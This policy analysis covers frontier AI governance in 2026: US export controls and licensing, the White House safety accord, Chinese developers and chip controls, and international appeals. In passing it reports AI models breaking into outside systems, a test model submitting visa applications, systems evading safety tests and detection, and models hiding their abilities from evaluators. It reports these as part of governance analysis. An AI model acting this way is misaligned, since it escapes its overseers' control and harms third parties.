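On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply the model to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Four days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July.

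One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, had already asked a court to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick's withdrawal of the order ended the restriction without settling whether the department had the power to impose it, so the department could try the same approach again.

### Licensing in practice

On the day Mythos 5 received its partial exemption, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of organisations vetted by the government. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", though the company considered it the best route to a wider release.

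Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly describes the government's arrangement with developers as voluntary in name only. In an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission to sell and faces a penalty if it sells without it. No law required OpenAI to ask permission for GPT-5.6. But two weeks earlier, the company had seen the government force a competitor's best models offline, which must have made the government's request harder to refuse.

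The two interventions had different legal bases. The letter to Anthropic relied on export law, while OpenAI was cooperating under an executive order that expressly disclaims licensing. Together they still came close to licensing, because the letter served as a threat that companies could avoid by cooperating under the order. In some respects the companies were worse off than under a real licensing law, which would normally set out criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

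The administration finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies accepted it at a White House meeting, according to Fortune (2026), but the government decided not to publish it, and smaller developers complained. A company that was not at the meeting may not know whether its next model is covered, while its largest competitors know the terms. This gives established companies an advantage, even if none of them asked for secrecy.

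Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open-weight models and doesn't apply to Chinese developers. A customer who finds a reviewed American model too restricted can download a Chinese one instead. The framework does nothing to prevent this, though the government can limit Chinese developers in other ways, such as chip controls.

### Which allies get access

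G7 leaders met in Evian, France, while both Anthropic models were offline. They discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). On 17 June, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat with Trump at a session with the G7 countries and their guests. The same day, China's top diplomat invited every country to join a proposed global organisation for AI cooperation.

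Europe's main source of power over American developers is the threat to bar their products from its market, but in the discussion at Evian, European governments had to worry that Washington would block the export of those products. A government that depends on American models for its own cyber defence is in a weak position to threaten their makers with a recall.

Withholding models hurts the United States too. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that the order against Anthropic undermined the administration's plan to spread American AI around the world. The order also strengthened the case for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to develop or run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. If more countries respond by building their own frontier companies, any future norm will need more critical adopters, and Washington will control a smaller share of them.

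Conner also asks whether the August framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The framework's text is secret, so the answer is not public. The question matters because other governments also want to test models. Britain has an AI Security Institute for this purpose, and the EU's AI Office can now test a model itself. By the reasoning of the June letter, a British official who logs in to an American model from London receives an export, so the United States could decide whether Britain may test the model and under what conditions.

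### A limit the government rejected

The export order seems to contradict the Pentagon's decision in February to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had objected to Anthropic's limits on how its models could be used, while the government now complained that the models had too few effective restrictions. In both cases, the government insisted that the final decision was its own. A Pentagon official had said that Congress makes the rules, but the executive branch took both actions, under laws Congress had written for other purposes.

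Just Security reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic in June because of the earlier dispute. There is no direct proof, and the reported flaw in the safeguards is another possible explanation. But Anthropic said other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and the government gave no public reason for treating it differently. Other companies may conclude that refusing one government demand will attract closer scrutiny later, whether or not that is what happened.

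Anthropic remained able to work with the government. In June officials approved Mythos 5 for organisations that defend critical infrastructure, and in September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an accord with Trump. This does not show that a company can keep a norm its home government rejects, because a company can survive such a dispute by giving up the limit that caused it. The designation shows more clearly that a company may be penalised for keeping a limit its government opposes.

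A government can also easily avoid a limit that only one company observes. If a competitor with a similar model accepts the military's terms, the government gets the use it wanted and the company that refused loses the contract. The limit would be much more effective if every frontier company adopted it. But the government is a large customer that can reward the first company to drop it, which makes such a pact fragile for the reason Olson gave.

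### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. As reported in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must set up four layers of control:

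1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
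4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose a developer has an alarm that should sound whenever a model under test tries to reach the internet. The internal team finds that the alarm sometimes fails, the outside auditor confirms it, and the board committee tells managers to repair it. The accord would have helped by making the problem harder to ignore. But the four layers don't specify how reliable the alarm must be or require training to stop until it works. The auditor checks whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The layers also don't require the company to publish the auditor's findings.

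News on the day of the signing showed why the second and fourth layers might be useful. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safety team that reports to independent directors can take its warnings to them if managers won't listen, but that helps only if the directors are willing to overrule the managers.

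The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start, while Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagrees. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks.

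Courts may provide some of the missing enforcement. Duball reports that a campaign group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under a California computer fraud law. The accord could also make future lawsuits easier. If a company publicly promises working controls but lacks them, customers or a state attorney general could argue that it misled the public, as California already alleges against OpenAI.

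Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both own large amounts of compute. Nvidia's signature is unusual because the company matters to frontier AI mainly as a supplier of chips, and the accord places no obligations on it as a supplier. A promise by Nvidia to sell large numbers of chips only to developers with working controls would have affected companies that had not signed.

### Deadlines and a task force

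The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement, which names SpaceX instead of xAI as the sixth company.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
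|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and review its compliance |

The Seoul deadline prompted several companies to publish safety policies, but these deadlines are easier to meet. A company can hire an auditor in December but give it little to audit, because the minimum standards are not due until a month later. All the commitments remain voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

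The task force had already begun asking companies for information. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to an Anthropic test in which a model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. California's SB 53 might not have required a company to report an incident like this, since nobody was hurt. A federal task force can ask for a report without waiting for a legislature to amend the law, but it is less clear what it could do to a company that refused.

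### Slowing down together

Shortly before the White House meeting, several technology executives, most prominently Amodei, had suggested slowing development, but the accord did not address its pace. If the companies agreed that development was too fast, they might want to set a slower schedule together, but American antitrust law makes that risky.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to delay better models resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output, because customers get less than they would if the companies competed. Good intentions may not justify it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

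A company can lawfully slow down on its own or campaign for a law that slows everyone. Companies can also usually cooperate on safety research and testing, provided each still decides what to sell and when. The accord is fairly close to this kind of cooperation, but its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. If they made six months of testing before every release a best practice, they would also be agreeing to delay their releases.

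If the world's frontier AI companies agreed to slow down together, the president's support would not fully protect the American ones from antitrust law. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' approval gave no immunity for price-fixing that Congress had not authorised. The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Only Congress can grant a secure exemption, so American companies would need its permission even if foreign governments or an international declaration endorsed the slowdown.

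An exemption would allow a pact but would not make the companies keep it. They would also need a law or some other penalty to stop them from speeding up again, as they do in Gan's model. A law limiting every developer's pace would solve both problems, because companies could obey it without agreeing on anything among themselves. But an exemption or a badly designed law could help the leading companies protect their position.

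### Enforcement without a shared standard

A company's home government can make a norm enforceable in a way that foreign endorsements cannot. If 150 states agreed that outsiders should test a model before its release, as in the earlier example, Anthropic could ignore them and lose some customers. By contrast, it complied with the Commerce Department's letter within hours. The United States has the same power over OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, so a norm it adopted and enforced would cover most of the critical adopters.

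A norm can still be international when a company's home government enforces it. Governments enforced the Montreal Protocol against their own chemical producers, and the Kimberley Process has legal force mainly through its members' laws. In both cases, though, governments first agreed on a standard and published it, so other countries could read the rules and complain if national officials failed to apply them.

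The American interventions of 2026 lacked that step. The test for covered models is classified, the framework is unpublished, and the order against Anthropic began as a private letter. Other governments and companies cannot share a standard they are unable to read. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, who argues that the United States has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a security asset but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it.

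Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew them could train a model to hide its abilities. This is a weaker reason for refusing to say which kinds of models the framework covers or how a company can challenge a decision. Secrecy also removes the public justifications that Finnemore and Sikkink treat as evidence of a norm.

The rules were also national in content. The June letter restricted users by nationality, so it applied to a Canadian office worker but not to an American criminal, who lost access only when Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. A norm against releasing a dangerous model would apply to both. The executive order aims to strengthen American cybersecurity and the country's "global AI dominance". These are ordinary goals for a government, but other countries have little reason to adopt American dominance as a goal.

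The evidence from 2026 suggests that the United States has done more to replace international norms with national policy than to enforce them. The accord is a partial exception because its text is public and its controls would make sense in any country. The stronger measures could also come closer to enforcing international norms if the government published its criteria, applied them to every American developer and let allied governments test the same models. None of this would require a treaty, but the United States would have to accept that other governments could use its published standard to criticise it.

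## DeepSeek, other Chinese developers and the Chinese government

The US government could take Anthropic's models offline because Anthropic is an American company. It has no such power over DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba or Z.ai, which are among China's leading AI developers. Of these four, only Z.ai signed the Seoul pledge. Chinese developers also usually publish their models' weights.

A norm that only American companies follow would restrict a capability only until a Chinese developer matched it. In late 2026 that delay was probably a matter of months. It may be growing, because Chinese companies still depend on advanced American chips, which the United States has made harder for them to use. The Chinese government could also restrict its companies, and it already has more legal control over what they offer the Chinese public than the US government has over American developers.

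### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a set of American mathematics competition problems, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months before R1's release. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes R1 as efficient and close to the frontier.

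The best-known figure for R1's cost, $5.6 million, is for V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from. DeepSeek got the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That is about two months of use for its 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000.

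SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also used distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. If so, a competitor had paid for part of the work. The exact cost remains somewhat unclear, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*.

The estimate of about $5.6 million is what a company that already had the chips, data and methods might spend to repeat V3's final training run. The SemiAnalysis estimate is closer to the price of becoming a frontier developer, which matters more for a norm because it determines how many new companies can enter. Few start-ups can spend $500 million on chips, but many large technology companies and governments can. R1 therefore suggests that a list of leading companies could quickly go out of date, though it is only weak evidence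 that almost anyone could build a frontier model.

DeepSeek, which never joined the Seoul list, released R1 eight months after the list appeared. In the earlier example of a pact among five firms, one outsider reduced the benefits of complying, and a second made the pact fail.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, under a licence that let anyone alter the model and sell products based on it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that R1 and V3 appealed to users because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even when other models performed better. Nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open too. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credited this to DeepSeek's example in blog posts, on social media and in private conversations.

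### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters (White, *Eight Days in China*). In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 17 July. James (2026), in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*, calls it the largest open-weight model ever released. An updated version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was available by 23 October, when Willison (2026) published a test of it.

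Estimates of the gap depend on the measure. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a benchmark for building web pages only five weeks after Fable 5's general release, but a model can lead on one benchmark and be well behind on others. In June, Elon Musk predicted that China would have a model of Fable 5's class in the first quarter of 2027, roughly seven to ten months after Fable 5's release. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it would not take that long (Morales (2026), in *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have*). By late November the outlook for Chinese developers had worsened, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

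These comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the best systems on each side is probably larger. A norm on hacking or biological weapons would require an estimate of the lag in those particular abilities, and a benchmark for web pages is a poor substitute.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose the American developers agree that only people who defend computer systems will get models that can break into them. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model nine months later, the agreement will have delayed public access to that capability by nine months. The delay could be valuable, because banks, hospitals and power companies could use the time to find and repair flaws in their software.

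The same nine months would help much less against a danger that defenders could not address in that time. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, producing and distributing a vaccine may take longer than the delay. A norm against releasing such a model needs to last, so the Chinese companies have to follow it too.

Once a company has published a model's weights, neither the company nor its government can recall them. Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department's order in June because its models ran on computers it controlled. If Beijing ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, Moonshot could shut down its own service and delete its own files, but other people's copies would keep working, and nobody would know where they all were. Stanford HAI points out that users can run open models on any suitable computers, so no central source of data fully tracks their spread. Users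 can also retrain an open model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

The size of the largest models limits who can run them. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A criminal with a laptop could not run it, but a company, a government or anyone with enough money to rent the chips could. Cloud providers might therefore be able to stop some dangerous uses of a model after its release, but they would have no control over people who have their own chips.

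Some Chinese developers have become more cautious about open release. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights in stages, and that Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. A staged release lets the developer stop if the first stage reveals a problem. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since a company can charge more for a model that customers cannot download.

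### Chips and distillation

The group of companies that can build frontier models is still small, mainly because building them takes so many advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia chips. Chinese chips are improving, but US export controls on chip-making machines make them more expensive to mass-produce. Moonshot's disclosures about Kimi K3 point to Nvidia chips made for export and chips from a second, unnamed supplier.

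Whether one Chinese company can get enough chips matters more than the total number in China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough to match an American training run on about 100,000 chips, and possibly enough to keep up as clusters grow to several hundred thousand. But if current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030. On this view, China could keep one company at the frontier for some years by concentrating its chips there. A norm would then have fewer companies to cover, and the Chinese government would presumably have great influence over the one it chose.

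Chinese companies have been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict this through licensing requirements aimed at Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans as saying that the company now releases a major model about every six months, and that this interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

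Less frequent releases could widen the gap. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the American frontier when it is released. With a release every six months, Moonshot's best model is between five and eleven months behind, or eight on average. With one release a year, it is between five and seventeen months behind, or eleven on average. The gap for China as a whole would grow by less, because other companies release models at different times.

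American companies are also getting better at preventing distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because of these safeguards, one person told Reuters, and the new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure from both the US government and American developers.

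This dependence strengthens the case for a norm among the leaders. If followers learn partly from the leaders' models, withholding a dangerous model also deprives them of training data. They might then take longer to catch up than they did when every leading model was on sale. The effect is hard to estimate because distillation is only one of the followers' methods.

Chip controls may not keep the group small for long. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says that a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they may buy with a licence, as they tried to develop their own chips. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, Washington will lose its main way of slowing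 them.

Chip controls also do not create a norm, because they limit what a Chinese developer can build without committing it to test or release its models in any particular way. The controls may make such a commitment harder to obtain, because they give Beijing a reason to treat American talk of safety as part of a commercial and military contest.

### Registration and labelling

China regulated generative AI less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion and register its algorithm with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. The regulator can also test the model, and in practice these rules work much like a licensing system.

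A technical standard lists 31 risks for companies to check, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible mark and information hidden in the file.

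In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that Chinese regulators have so far understood safety mainly as regime security. One official benchmark, for example, has a category for "sensitive politics" that includes territorial sovereignty and major national policies. A model could pass a test like this and still help someone attack a power grid.

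The 2023 rules also do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore use a dangerous model internally, or offer it only to foreigners, without registering it. California's SB 53 and the EU code come closer to covering the development of a frontier model, though their penalties are weaker than refusing to let a company operate.

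### Pledges and planned legislation

Chinese companies have made safety commitments of their own. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group that works under the guidance of Chinese ministries, published a set signed by seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open with users and support safety research.

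These promises resemble the Seoul pledge in many respects, but they do not require a company to set thresholds for severe risk or to stop if it cannot stay below them. DeepSeek signed them, so its absence from the Seoul list does not mean it refused every safety commitment. It may have been more willing to join a Chinese scheme, or one with weaker requirements.

Government policy has meanwhile come closer to addressing the risks discussed at Seoul. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, adds the risk that people will lose control of AI systems, according to Thorbecke. The framework is a policy document and does not itself impose penalties. In November, officials announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such a law could close the gap in the 2023 rules if it covered training and internal use.

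### What Chinese companies publish

SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
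|---|---|---|
| Published safety results for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Results available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The figures cover only published test results, and the companies may have run other tests privately. They had to test some of these models to register them. The total also goes back to 2021, before most companies anywhere published such results, and gives minor models the same weight as flagships. A count of flagship models from 2026 alone would probably look better. Even so, outsiders could see test results before launch for only nine models in almost six years, and only two of the nine companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, had signed the Seoul pledge.

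Several companies have since disclosed more. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke says no major Chinese AI company had done this before. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, the Future of Life Institute had already described Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

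It is too early to call this a lasting change. The examples come from a few weeks in late 2026, when AI safety was prominent in the news and the Chinese government had just announced its plans for a law. But the companies published these reports voluntarily, while competing closely with each other. That is some evidence that the norm of disclosure has begun to reach China.

Chinese institutes also test models, though often without naming them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, works with the industry alliance to persuade companies to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models but most of the results are anonymised. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it prevents customers and foreign governments from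 knowing which models are risky.

### China's own international body

In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, report that President Xi Jinping opened the conference where WAICO began, his first time attending the annual event since it started in 2018. Xi promised to support open-source models and to provide AI as an "international public good", and warned that unequal access could cause "new historical injustices".

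This message appeals to countries that cannot build a frontier model. While the US government was deciding which foreigners could use Anthropic's best models, Chinese companies were offering weights that nobody could later take away. A norm against publishing dangerous weights would be awkward for the Chinese government, because it would restrict something that China presents as a gift to developing countries. Alibaba has kept its strongest model closed, which suggests that the companies may be more flexible about this than the government is in its speeches.

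Wong and Fedasiuk fear that the spread of Chinese models and diplomacy will establish Chinese standards abroad, making it easier for Chinese companies to export and more expensive for American ones to comply. They therefore want the United States to participate more in international bodies. Their argument resembles the theory of raising rivals' costs, applied to countries. Officials in Beijing could make the same argument about a safety standard that Anthropic or OpenAI had helped to write.

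### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials argued that talks could give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses. The two sides held their first discussion in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 24 September 2026).

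During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. They also promised to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. According to the American text, both countries agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it AI throughout.

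An incident channel could help even without a shared standard. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese company's servers, as models have done to other companies, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the channel would not oblige developers in either country to prevent further incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on overseas data centres took effect. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower agreement in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. According to China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting, AI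 should remain "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Neither government has explained how the military agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Thorbecke calls the military agreement the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. It may still reduce the risk of accidental war, but it is a norm for armed forces. Nothing the two governments have announced restricts what DeepSeek or OpenAI may train, or requires either company to test a model before release.

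### Whether Beijing would bind its companies

On an optimistic reading, Beijing could impose a norm on its companies faster than Washington could. It already decides which AI services the Chinese public may use, and its crackdown on digital platforms in 2021 showed that it will accept large commercial losses. Chinese developers also cannot easily sue to block a rule or lobby a legislature to weaken it, as American companies have done. Thorbecke adds that a government so concerned with control has little reason to tolerate machines it cannot control.

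The other reading is that China will resist norms written by American companies and their allies. When Dario Amodei published an essay in September 2026 describing AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role in setting standards. The Seoul pledge, which drew on the policies of three American or American-owned companies, did not offer China that role.

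The two readings are compatible because one concerns the Chinese government's power and the other its willingness to use it. The evidence about its power is much stronger. Since 2023 the government has been able to require developers to publish safety tests, yet SemiAnalysis found almost no published tests, which suggests that publication was not a priority until recently. Framework 3.0 and the planned law suggest that the government's priorities may be changing, but neither yet sets a binding limit on a frontier model.

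American policy is an obstacle too. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said after the September agreement that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If Washington rejects joint rules and Beijing rejects American ones, the most likely form of agreement is for each government to adopt similar requirements separately. Tang Jie has said safety will require international cooperation once AI systems can improve themselves, and both governments now say humans should stay in control. Both might therefore accept a requirement to test for loss of control before release, particularly if Chinese officials helped write it.

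## The international appeals to companies in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, several governments and a British foundation appealed directly to frontier AI companies. Norway and Finland launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September, and AI executives addressed the UN Security Council two days later. In November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting between King Charles III and technology leaders.

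Most of the governments involved have little legal power over the leading developers. The United States and China, which have the most, signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call. None of the published texts carries a penalty. The Paris Call comes closest to giving companies duties, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. But parts of it are weaker than what many of the same governments had demanded seven weeks earlier.

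### The September call

The September call cites recent cases of AI systems that got round safety tests and broke into real computer systems. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes separate requests of companies, governments and the UN's members:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
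- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

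Leaders or ministers of twenty countries signed this version, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because the statement was still open for endorsement. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories.

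Twenty states are about 10% of the UN's members, far short of Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one third. More seriously, none of the twenty is the home state of any of the five best-resourced developers. The European Commission is the signatory with the most legal power over those companies.

The demand that companies adopt "mandatory" testing is slightly odd, because a company can make tests compulsory only for its own staff, not for its competitors. Governments can require all companies to run tests, at least on models sold in their own markets, and the EU already requires evaluations of the largest models. The signatories outside the EU could pass similar laws, but a small country that did so alone would risk losing access to the models, which is a good reason to seek a common standard first.

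### Executives at the Security Council

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September and called a high-level meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. The Council had put AI on its agenda only once before, in 2023, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026). The article, published on the day of the meeting, cites a Reuters report that representatives of DeepSeek and Moonshot would probably brief the Council.

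DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear among the invited speakers in a report for Xinhua, China's state news agency. The report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), names only Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. A French official had given the same four names the day before (*AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Xinhua would have had good reason to report a speech by a Chinese company, so DeepSeek and Moonshot probably did not brief the Council, though they may have attended.

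Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Altman also called for fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do.

Altman's most demanding statement was that the companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer and resembles the promise to stop that OpenAI made at Seoul and later loosened. Others can judge OpenAI by it, but the speech did not commit the company to it, and the White House accord that OpenAI signed six days later contains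 no such rule.

Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States have already renounced those weapons under a 1972 convention, so the ban would add little to their obligations. He also proposed systems that let states evaluate and verify the capabilities of frontier models. These would affect developers much more, because outsiders would need access to the models.

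The governments disagreed about who should make the rules. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, wanted states to write them together within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments must make AI companies transparent. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said the speed of progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador argued that each state should set its own controls and that international dialogue should be between governments, which would exclude the companies.

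The Security Council can bind every UN member, as it did in 1998 when it banned the trade in uncertified Angolan diamonds. But the United States, Russia and China can each veto a resolution. After these speeches, a binding resolution on the pace of AI development looks very unlikely.

### What the Paris Call asks of companies

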